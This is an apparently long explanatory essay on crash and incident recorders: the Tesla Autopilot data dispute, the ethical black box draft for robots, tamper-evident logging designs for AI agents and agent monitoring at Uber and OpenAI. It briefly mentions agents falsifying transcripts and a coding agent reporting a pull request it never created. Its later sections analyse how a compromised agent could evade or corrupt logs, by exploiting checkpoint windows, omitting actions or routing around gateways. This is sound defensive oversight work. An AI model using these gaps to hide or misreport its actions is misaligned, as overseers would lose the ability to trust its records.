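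On the night of the crash, this took about three minutes. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Washington Post*) reports that Tesla's server acknowledged receipt and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file removes its entry from the storage index and frees the space, but the contents remain until new data overwrites them. Trial testimony described the unlinking as standard practice in Teslas. It left the company with the only copy that anyone could open by ordinary means.

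The remaining data in the car was nearly lost. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the Autopilot computer and the car's media unit to a Tesla service center, where one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged a meeting. The technician gave the investigator a thumb drive of data and said the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data that day. An expert for the plaintiffs told the jury that switching on the computer could start automatic processes, including software updates, that used the same storage as the snapshot.

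When the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla produced video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs but not the snapshot. The company said it had searched its servers using the computer's identification number and the trip identifier, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the package. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both units from the Highway Patrol. They hired a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He found the snapshot within minutes in a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers from the start.

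The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot, trying to delete it from the servers and steering the police away from it. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, and told jurors that Tesla had no reason to hide evidence that helped its defense. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She called the failure negligent, refused to enter judgment against Tesla as a punishment, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. At the trial that summer, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. That testimony is hard to reconcile with an innocent failure to find the data, though it does not establish who acted or why.

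Both sides relied on the recovered data. In the video made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead while planning a path straight through the parked truck. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that radar logs, which Tesla had produced late, would establish that the car detected the obstacle from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. They said this proved the car had information it could have used to warn McGee. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react.

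In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the data had inflamed the jury and was irrelevant to whether the car was defective. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, with support from business groups in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

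Whichever account of Tesla's conduct is right, the central record was of no use as evidence for more than five years, even though the upload had worked. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla only because the car's copy had survived by accident. Greentheonly told the *Post* that Tesla had since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a similar wreck today. Such controls make a record harder for intruders to alter, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check the manufacturer's claims. Courts face a related problem when the evidence is a company's chat logs.

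### What each record can show about an automated driving fault

| Record | Can help establish | Leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedal use and sometimes steering just before the impact | What the sensors detected and what the software planned |
| Storage system for automated driving | Whether the system was on and had asked the driver to take over | Why the system acted as it did |
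| Crash snapshot | What the system detected and the path it planned | Whether a safer design should have acted differently |
| Manufacturer's records of many trips | Whether the same fault or misuse keeps recurring | Faults that the car does not measure or transmit |

When Toyota drivers complained of cars that accelerated on their own, NHTSA began obtaining event data recorder readings in 2010, and these helped it work out the cause of each crash it studied. Such a simple record can be enough when the dispute is largely about what the driver and the car physically did, as it was here. If software allegedly failed to recognize a truck, pedal and speed data cannot settle the question, and an investigator needs the software's inputs. Similarly, an investigator of an AI agent needs the content of the web page or file the agent read before acting, in addition to the command it ran.

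Other faults become visible only over many trips. McGee had received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A strikeout disabled Autopilot after a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, but the driver could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. One of the 23 came on the drive that ended in the crash. A plaintiffs' expert believed that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla dismissed this as speculation. Even a 20-second recorder would have missed nearly all of this history. A manufacturer monitoring strikeouts as they accumulated could have noticed the pattern weeks before anyone was hurt, if it was looking for drivers who kept ignoring the warnings.

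## The "ethical black box" for robots

When a robot injures someone, investigators may have no recorder to examine. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at UWE Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centered computing at Oxford, proposed that every robot carry one as standard. Like a flight data recorder, it would continuously store the robot's sensor readings and internal state. They call it "ethical" because they think deploying a robot without one is irresponsible.

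Winfield and Jirotka argue that investigators need such data to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that nobody can fairly assign responsibility without knowing this. They also doubt that the public will trust robots without the data. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield went further and called for a legal requirement covering all robots "and some AIs".

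In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) expect the need to grow. Factory robots mostly work behind safety cages, with trained operators, but social robots, which are designed to work among people, will operate in homes and hospitals alongside children and frail adults who have had no training. Accidents involving social robots are also hard to count. The researchers knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because the national press reported it.

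### The 2022 draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for the recorder's data. The recorder holds one "meta data" record, which identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. It also holds one "data data" record, an index that gives the number of stored records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go. All the other records are "robot data", which can include sensor readings, motor commands, actual motor positions, camera stills, sound, and the user's commands with the robot's replies.

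Manufacturers can leave out any field of the robot data except the time, the record's size and a checksum, so a recorder could comply while storing no images, sound or decisions.

The robot data records form a ring buffer with n positions, where n depends on the storage capacity. Record k goes into position ((k − 1) mod n) + 1. With n = 4, for example, record 5 overwrites record 1.

| Just written | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
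| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Record 5 | **5** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Record 6 | 5 | **6** | 3 | 4 |
| Record 9 | **9** | 6 | 7 | 8 |

After record 9 is written, the oldest remaining record is record 6. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera image every ten, which makes 36 records a minute. At that rate, a recorder with room for 400 records, as in the draft's sample index, would hold only about the last 11 minutes. A full day would need room for 51,840 records. At the draft's sample image size, a day of camera stills would take up about 5.3 GB, so a much longer window would be feasible.

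All robot data shares one loop, so the user's command to halt is overwritten as quickly as a routine wheel reading. A separate loop for rare events would keep them far longer and take little space. The draft also has no trigger to stop overwriting after an accident. A care robot that keeps moving after its user falls would overwrite the evidence, as the Alaska Airlines voice recorder did at the gate.

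### Recording a decision and its reason

One optional field stores a four-digit code for the robot's decision, followed by a reason in words. In the draft's sample record, a wheeled robot turns left, and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". An investigator can check that reason against the record's readings from eight infrared sensors, six of which read 0.05 while two neighboring sensors read 0.23 and 0.15. The investigator would also need the manufacturer's list of codes to interpret the decision code, because the draft does not standardize them.

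The reason field suits robots that follow explicit rules, since the reason can be the rule that applied. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis, Winfield and colleagues hoped that a recorder could capture each step of a robot's ethical reasoning and so reveal exactly why it chose wrongly. But they warned that any explanation simple enough for people to follow will misrepresent a sufficiently complex system. If a language model controlled the robot, its stated reason would have the same weakness as an agent's written reasoning. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues accept that investigators should weigh the robot's account against other evidence rather than take it at face value.

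Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's operation. This conflicts with another of the project's aims, that a robot should be able to answer "Why did you just do that?" by consulting its own log. The draft acknowledges the conflict in a footnote.

The one-way flow protects the robot from the recorder, but the robot's controller still supplies the recorder's data and could supply false data. The draft also allows the recorder to be a software module inside the controller, where an intruder might reach both.

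### What a checksum can detect

Each record ends with a checksum, a short value that the recorder computes from the record's contents. A reader repeats the computation and compares the results. In a simplified version where the checksum is the sum of the digits, a battery reading of 255 has a checksum of 12. If a memory fault changes the reading to 215, the digits add up to 8, and the mismatch reveals the error. But someone who deliberately changes 255 to 215 can also change the checksum to 8, and the altered record will pass the check.

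The draft specifies a 64-bit checksum using a "non-cryptographic hash function, to be determined", though most of its tables leave room for only 32 bits. Even a 32-bit checksum would miss random damage only about once in four billion cases. A longer checksum would not stop a forger, because anyone who knows the method can compute a new one to match an altered record.

Nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same cryptographic hash, but a forger can replace both the record and the hash if they are stored together. A copy of the original hash kept beyond the forger's reach would reveal the change. Alternatively, the recorder can compute the check value with a secret key or sign the record digitally, so that a forger without the key cannot produce a valid replacement. The key then has to be kept from anyone with a motive to change the log, which may include the robot's owner or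 manufacturer. Checking records one at a time does not reveal that someone has removed a whole record, so tamper-evident logs link their entries together.

Although the draft defines the recorder as a system for "securely recording" data, its checksum protects against accidental corruption but not deliberate tampering. Stronger designs already existed. The bibliography of *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists a 2019 paper by White and colleagues on using a blockchain to make robot logs immutable. The draft may lack such protection because it was an early version. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete because it specified only the data and its format.

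The draft also has no rules on encryption, consent or who may read the log, even though the recorder can store pictures and sound from inside someone's home. Five years earlier, Charisi and colleagues had listed privacy among the questions that needed research.

### Staged accidents

Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues developed the recorder in a research project called RoboTIPS, which also staged accidents for investigators to solve. In the first scenario, an older woman named Rose falls at home and her assistance robot fails to call for help.

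In a 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues work through an invented investigation of Rose's fall. The log shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's network hub in the previous 24 hours and had asked aloud for help, which Rose probably did not understand. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but could not raise the alarm. They recommend a backup connection that would let the robot report such faults to a maintenance engineer. The local log could explain the failure afterwards, but preventing it would have required a live message to someone able to fix the connection. Because the case is invented, it illustrates the researchers' method but does not test it.

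They then used the same scenario to study witnesses. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people online in November 2020. Each played the neighbor who finds Rose, choosing what to do as a researcher narrated the scene and showed illustrations. During the scene, the robot said it could not connect to the internet. Asked to recount events right afterwards, several participants left out the robot speaking or moving closer, even when prompted. A log could fill such gaps. However, people looking at drawings on a video call may pay less attention than real witnesses, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that distraction could explain some of the omissions.

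In 2022 the team staged Rose's accident with volunteers and a real Pepper robot, first as a pilot and then in full. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the investigators correctly deduced the robot's role both times. A 2023 exercise was about a girl who became distressed after a software virus changed how her robotic dog behaved. The investigators again found the cause. This time the team staged only the investigation, partly because acting out psychological harm to a child would have been unethical.

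### The exoskeleton investigation

The best-documented exercise took place in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse scene involving a powered suit that helps its wearer bend and straighten the elbows. Once a second, the suit sent 12 values by Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored the log. Six were muscle-sensor readings and the resulting commands to the suit's motors, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

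Volunteers played the wearer, Paul; his co-worker and supervisor, Mike; a second supervisor; a senior manager; and a paramedic. One of the paper's co-authors played the manufacturer's expert. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot in advance. The two investigators arrived after the performance and knew only the type of robot involved.

In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the suit's strength to push him. Paul denies it and says Mike was goading him. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and starts lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. He later says the suit stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. The manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

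The investigators could not determine whose account of the scuffle was right. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But they had little confidence in that conclusion because an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data. A shove from the shoulder or body might also have left the elbow readings unchanged.

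The investigators were much more confident about the falling box. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the accident, which pointed to a complete loss of power. This supported Paul's account over the manager's. The organizers had deliberately cut the power at a safe moment, so they knew the investigators were right.

Winfield and colleagues report that all-zero records could also mean a fault in the recorder, so they go too far in calling the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. Paul's testimony and the paramedic's difficulty moving the stiff arm made a power loss more likely. After the exercise, the team recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. An AI agent's log needs something similar, since an hour without entries could mean the agent was idle or that logging had failed.

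The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that would plot or replay it. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

The organizers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can check the investigators' conclusions. The exercise can also expose practical problems, such as the missing heartbeat, before anyone gets hurt. But these exercises cannot measure how much the recorder helped, because the published accounts describe no second team that investigated the same accident without the log. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, adds that the same expert, Carl Macrae, was lead investigator for all three main simulations, so the results may partly reflect Macrae's skill.

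The volunteers also had no job, reputation or lawsuit at stake, and nobody in the exoskeleton exercise tried to alter or withhold the log. The investigators received it the same day, before it could be overwritten. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs' main difficulty was getting the data at all.

### Adoption

The team promised further versions of the draft standard, but their 2024 exoskeleton paper still cites the 2022 version. They presented the draft to robotics experts and policy makers at a roundtable with a UK parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. There is little sign that manufacturers have adopted the draft.

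Other researchers support the idea but see obstacles. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends the ethical black box but warns that designers must first decide which ethical measures to record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after incidents, considers adoption the harder problem. It argues that people will use logging only if it takes few resources and is on by default.

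Developers may have a stronger incentive to record robot data for debugging than for accident investigation. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recording all the data from each robot run, including sensor data and the state of the control software, with tools to replay it afterwards. Such a log would contain far more than the draft standard requires, and the replay tools resemble what the exoskeleton investigators wanted. But the developer would hold the log, and an outsider would need permission or legal authority to see it. Aviation has independent agencies with that authority. In their 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues were still asking whom to call to investigate an accident with a social robot.

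## Tamper-evident recorders built for AI agents

The checksums in the draft standard for robot recorders cannot detect a forged or missing record. Recorders designed for AI agents address both problems by linking the records and giving outsiders cryptographic fingerprints of the log. Most of the cryptography is decades old, and three papers from 2026 apply it to agents.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, such as the 32 bytes that the widely used SHA-256 produces. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint as well as the new record:

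hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is record number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the recorder writes five records:

1. The user asks for more disk space.
2. The agent lists the folders.
3. The agent deletes a folder of invoices.
4. The agent empties the recycle bin.
5. The agent reports that it removed temporary files.

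If someone later changes "deletes" to "opens" in record 3, the record no longer matches h₃. If someone removes record 3, record 4 no longer matches h₄, because the recorder computed h₄ from h₃, not h₂.

But the formula contains no secret, so an intruder who controls the machine can change record 3 and then recompute h₃, h₄ and h₅ almost instantly. The intruder can also delete records 4 and 5, because the first three still form a valid chain. A hash chain stored beside its log therefore exposes only changes made without recomputing the hashes.

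### Keys that change with every record

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret that the machine keeps only briefly. The machine shares a first key, k₁, with a trusted machine that it contacts now and then. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank's computer. After each record, the recorder uses the current key to compute a check value for the latest fingerprint in the chain. It then derives the next key,

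kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

and erases the old one. Anyone can run a hash function forwards, but nobody can feasibly run it backwards. An intruder who takes over after record 5 finds k₆ but cannot recover k₃, and so cannot produce a valid check value for an altered record 3. The trusted machine still has k₁, from which it can derive every later key and check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey derive encryption keys in a similar way, so the intruder cannot read the earlier records either.

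The method works only if no copy of an old key survives. That is harder to guarantee on a rented virtual machine, where a snapshot from an hour ago may still contain the key used at that time.

Deleting records from the end of a log is harder to detect than editing them. If the intruder deletes records 4 and 5, the remaining three still have valid check values. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the recorder write a closing record when the log ends. The intruder can't forge one in position 4 without k₄, so a finished log with no closing record is suspicious, although a machine that crashes also leaves no closing record.

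Anyone who holds k₁, including the owner of the trusted machine, can also forge the entire log. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version based on digital signatures, which Kelsey considered far more practical. Signatures let a checker verify the records without being able to forge them.

### Checkpoints and Merkle trees

A checkpoint guards against a dishonest log keeper as well as an intruder, because someone else holds the signed fingerprint. Suppose the recorder sends h₅ to an outside timestamping service. Any later change to the five records produces a different final fingerprint, and nobody can alter the service's copy from the agent's machine. The table assumes that an intruder takes over after record 5 and recomputes every hash that needs to change.

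| Tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain with changing keys | Chain with a checkpoint after record 5 | Chain with a checkpoint after record 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edits record 3 | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Removes record 3 | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Cuts off records 4 and 5 | Missed | Revealed only if a closing record is due | Revealed | Missed |
| Replaces all five records | Missed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |

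Recorders normally send checkpoints at intervals, so the last column shows the usual situation. Records made since the last checkpoint remain exposed. The intruder could cut off records 4 and 5, or replace them with invented ones, and the log would still agree with the checkpoint. If the recorder also used changing keys, the intruder could still cut off the two records but could not rewrite them.

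Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval between contacts with the trusted machine as a "knob" that a designer sets according to how often intruders are likely to break in. A machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection doesn't need their method, because it can send each record to the trusted machine immediately. Most AI agents have such a connection, since they already call a model on a server. Privacy is therefore a more likely reason than connectivity to keep an agent's log local. A checkpoint suits that purpose because it sends out a 32-byte fingerprint and none of the log's content.

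Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines exchange their latest fingerprints and enter them in each other's logs, so no special service is needed to receive them. Two companies whose agents do business together could do this, and neither could then change its earlier log entries undetected.

The chain also creates a privacy problem when the log's keeper has to prove something to an outsider. To prove that record 3 contributed to h₅, the keeper would have to hand over records 4 and 5 as well. A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each record separately, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until only one, the root, remains. If the checkpoint contains the root, the keeper can prove that record 3 belongs to the log by supplying that record and one neighboring fingerprint from each level of the tree. The proof needs three fingerprints for a log of five records, seven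 (224 bytes) for 100 records, and 20 for a million.

Checkpoints also need a signing key, and an intruder who copies the key can forge them. A security chip can sign data without releasing the key, so the intruder cannot copy it and use it elsewhere. But while the intruder controls the recorder, the chip will sign any false record the recorder submits.

### Overwriting without breaking the chain

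Schneier and Kelsey assume that the log's storage never fills up, but a ring buffer is designed to fill up. Suppose the recorder in the example has room for only three records. After it writes record 5, records 1 and 2 are gone. A checker can't verify record 3 without h₂, and can't tell whether the recorder overwrote the first two records as usual or an intruder deleted them.

The recorder can preserve the link by saving h₂ in a signed note when it erases the two records. The note should also give the number of the last erased record and the time of erasure. It must be hard to forge, or an intruder could erase record 3 too and write a note that makes the loss look routine. Sending the note out with the next checkpoint helps guard against forgery, as does a fixed rule for erasure. For example, if the recorder may erase only records more than 30 days old, a note covering yesterday's records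 is evidence of tampering.

With Merkle trees, the recorder can erase a whole batch and keep only its signed root. For a batch of 100 records of 512 bytes each, the root takes up 1/1,600 of the space the records did. Nobody can reconstruct the erased records from the root, but it can authenticate a copy that survives elsewhere, such as in a backup.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a prototype that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and public checkpoints. It intercepts each tool call and writes a record with eight parts:

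| Part | What the recorder stores |
| --- | --- |
| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed |
| Policy | Which automatic checks examined the proposal, and their verdicts |
| Approval | Who authorized the action, when, and what the prompt showed them |
| Execution | The exact command or request that ran |
| Effects | The result, error or change in the system |
| Context | The documents and earlier outputs behind the action, and whether it ran on a test or live system |
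| Code | Fingerprints of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation | Which other agent requested the action, and with what authority |

For example, after a coding agent deletes a live database, an investigator could compare the command a person approved with the one that ran. The "effects" part also covers something many agent logs leave out.

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that reasoning varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Investigators therefore lose evidence that Ezell and colleagues want them to have.

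The recorder converts each record to a standard sequence of bytes before hashing it, so that two programs that order the same fields differently still get the same hash. The chain contains these hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool's name. The full contents stay in a separate encrypted store, with a different key for each record, so an auditor investigating three records out of a thousand needs only three keys. This protection is weaker against a court order, because a single key for the batch unlocks every record in it.

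In the main tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree after every 100 records and combines its root with the fingerprint of the previous batch. It posts the resulting 32 bytes to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organization controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that the blockchain is not always necessary. Write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed to trust it. The blockchain is most useful when two organizations dispute what their agents did and never agreed on a neutral party.

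Frequent checkpoints shorten the exposure but cost more. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and projected the fees for 100,000 records:

| Records per checkpoint | Longest exposure at one record a second | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum | Cost on Ethereum itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
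| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Even a 100-second gap between checkpoints can be too long. Suppose a recorder writes one record a second and sends a checkpoint every 100 records. If an agent does something harmful at a random moment and gains control of the recorder 20 seconds later, the record of the harmful act would still be exposed 80% of the time. Agents also work in bursts, so one that stops after 40 records could leave them exposed for hours unless the recorder also sends checkpoints on a timer.

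The recording itself took little time or storage. The median record took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes in total, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents those totals as the added overhead. Leaving aside checkpoints, the increase over a plain log would add about 0.3 seconds and 2.4 MB to a job of 10,000 tool calls. The slowest 1% of records took around 30 milliseconds each because the recorder was also preparing a checkpoint. That would add about 3 seconds more to the same job, though a finished product could prepare checkpoints in the background. These figures come from artificial workloads. Replays of five real coding sessions showed a similar pattern, but those sessions contained only 38 events.

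They then tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those to the final record, which has no later record to reveal the change. Adding Merkle trees caught all of them. These tests left the old hashes in place. An intruder who recomputed them would create what the paper calls a fork, a second log that is internally consistent. Forks are therefore a better test of whether a recorder can detect a capable forger. The version with outside checkpoints, which keep a copy of the log's fingerprint elsewhere, detected all ten forks, while the other versions detected none.

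The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could search the log. A text search for the automatic check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. This is useful, but it comes from how the recorder organizes its data, and an ordinary database with the same fields would presumably work as well.

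Checkpoints do not preserve the log, so if the encrypted store is lost and there is no other copy, the blockchain proves only that a log existed. An operator with something to hide could delete the log and take the blame for losing it, or delay a checkpoint to leave time to alter the log. Someone outside would have to watch for late checkpoints, much as the exoskeleton researchers wanted a regular "heartbeat" to show that a robot was still working.

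### Choosing which records to checkpoint first

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a similar design but reports no tests of its speed or security. The paper responds to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents tried to falsify transcripts. Its most useful addition is a rule for when to checkpoint. The recorder would checkpoint high-impact events immediately, such as human approvals, privilege changes, data transfers and calls to outside tools, and would checkpoint routine messages later in batches.

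This would shorten the time the most important records are exposed, with little overhead, if someone can identify them in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that agents mostly fail through a wrong sequence of actions, and each step may look routine. A rule based on single events would then leave the crucial records in the slow batch.

Brömme also notes that a checkpoint shows a record existed no later than the checkpoint, but not when the event happened or which of two events came first. If several agents send checkpoints at once, their order on a blockchain may depend on fees and network delays. The order of events matters when an auditor wants to know whether a person approved a change before an agent made it. Brömme proposes a central gateway that numbers events as they pass through and links each to the one before. The auditor then has to trust the gateway's numbering, but could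 detect later changes to it.

### Checking the machine that writes the log

A signature on a log identifies the key that signed it, but the software that used the key may not be the software the operator claims to run. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* addresses this with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. As the computer starts, it sends the chip a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, and the chip updates an internal register:

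new register = H(old register ‖ fingerprint of the software)

The register is thus a hash chain of the software the machine has loaded. On request, the chip signs the register's value with a key it does not release. An independent verifier compares this signed value, called a quote, with the value the approved software should produce.

The paper's scheme ties each quote to a particular action. The chip signs the register together with a hash of the action's recorded outcome and a random number from the verifier. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old quote, and including the outcome in the hash prevents anyone from attaching the quote to a different result.

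In the paper's experiment, the verifier accepted a valid, fresh quote, flagged a mismatch when the fingerprint standing in for the AI model changed, and rejected an old quote and a forged outcome. But the chip was emulated in software, the action record was artificial, and no AI model was loaded or measured. So the experiment shows that the steps work together, without testing how well a real machine would resist an attack.

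Attestation would also have to cover every relevant machine. When a coding agent runs on a laptop but calls a model on a provider's server, a quote from the laptop cannot establish which model answered, so the provider would have to supply its own quote. Reviewers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier, as the paper acknowledges.

### A proposed common format

Logs from different companies' agents are hard to compare because each product stores its transcripts differently. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The format has entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, all inside a signed envelope. Unlike the Agent Flight Recorder, it can record written reasoning, including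 reasoning that the model's provider has encrypted. An investigator can read encrypted reasoning only with the provider's cooperation.

The proposal is still at an early stage. Its first version dates from February 2026. At an IETF meeting on 16 March, its backers asked for a new working group or a place in the existing group on vCon, a format for recording conversations between people. Birkholz and colleagues submitted a second version on 31 August, still as individuals rather than for a working group. Drafts of this kind expire after six months unless renewed, and the IETF warns readers to treat them only as work in progress.

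Birkholz and colleagues' slides for the March meeting promised "cryptographic proof" that recorded behavior was actual behavior, but the draft itself makes a much weaker claim. It states that a valid signature does not guarantee that the contents are true, and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. It requires software that builds a record gradually to sign only at the end of the conversation or at defined checkpoints. If an agent works all day, signing only at the end would leave the whole day's record open to undetected changes.

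### When an intact log is wrong

The main objection to tamper-evident logs in general is that they protect a record after the recorder has written it but cannot make it true or complete. Kelsey raised this objection to his own method in the message that Travis H. quoted, warning that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

In the disk-space example, a compromised recorder could write "opens a folder of invoices" while the agent deletes the folder. The hash chain, the changing keys and the checkpoint would then protect the false entry. Brömme describes the same danger for messages between agents, where a compromised logger could suppress the real message and checkpoint a harmless substitute. Schneier and Kelsey add that an intruder could wait several hours and then log a fake attack to mislead investigators about when the break-in happened. Omitting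 an action takes even less skill, and if the action never reaches the Agent Flight Recorder, the sequence numbers have no gap and the batch passes every check.

One response is to record events somewhere the agent cannot control. A company could run a gateway on a separate machine, give it the passwords for outside services, and make the agent send every request through it. The agent could not use those services without leaving a record, and could not edit that record. This works only if the agent has no other route to the services, and an agent that can run its own scripts may find one. Even if it doesn't, a log entry such as "ran cleanup.py" does not show what the script did. A second recorder in the operating system could log the files the script deleted, if the recorder ran under an account the agent could not use.

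The recorder also has to be separate from the agent in practice. The IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of slides about the draft, stresses that the format names the recording software separately from the agent. In the slides' example, though, the recording software is Claude Code, the program that runs the agent. This arrangement stops the model from keeping a tool call out of the record merely by not mentioning it. But a command the agent issues may be able to edit Claude Code's transcript before anyone signs it, and naming the recorder separately doesn't prevent that.

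Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation could strengthen the gateway. The gateway would run in a protected part of the processor, and outsiders could confirm that it was an unmodified copy of published software. A company could then no longer switch off part of the recording unnoticed. The suggestion remains untested, and the researchers accept that a stolen attestation key or a route outside the gateway could still defeat it. Attestation also can't correct the software's design, so if the published version fails to record a certain kind of action, the unmodified copy will too.

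The third possibility is to compare the agent's log with logs kept by the services it used. Amazon's CloudTrail, for instance, records activity in a customer's cloud account and links its log files through a chain of fingerprints. If CloudTrail lists 41 changes to a company's storage and the agent's log lists 40, one change probably went unrecorded. An action that appears only in the agent's log might be invented, like the pull request that a coding agent reported but never created. Brömme's proposal needs an outside source like this, because a monitor can't detect a missing event unless something else shows that the event should be there.

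This check is probably the strongest of the three against a dishonest operator, who would have to corrupt a log that another company holds. It also needs no new hardware. But the service's log may record only the account that made a request. If employees and several agents share that account, investigators may be unable to tell which of them acted. Giving each agent its own credentials, and each request a number that appears in both logs, would largely solve this. The provider also has to be neutral, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, and Amazon would not be in a dispute over its own conduct.

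Many actions never reach an outside service. If the invoices existed only on the laptop's disk, no outside service would have a record of their deletion, but if the folder was synchronized to a cloud service, that service might have logged the deletion and might still have the files.

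## Continuous telemetry at Uber and OpenAI

A tamper-evident log can help investigators after an incident, but it does not alert anyone that an incident has happened. Uber and OpenAI both run software that reads AI agents' activity soon after it occurs and passes suspicious cases to staff. Uber monitors third-party coding agents that its employees run on company laptops. OpenAI monitors agents built on its own models. At first it mainly monitored its staff's coding agents and some training runs, and it later extended the monitoring to much more of its training and testing.

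### Uber's hourly sensor

Ordinary security software on a laptop can detect that a program opened a file or contacted a website, but not why. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize a ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking work, and the agent reads the laptop's login keys and contacts an outside server. Either action could be part of normal programming, and they look suspicious only when compared with the employee's request. *ADR*, short for Agentic AI Detection and Response (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes Uber's system for collecting both the requests and the actions.

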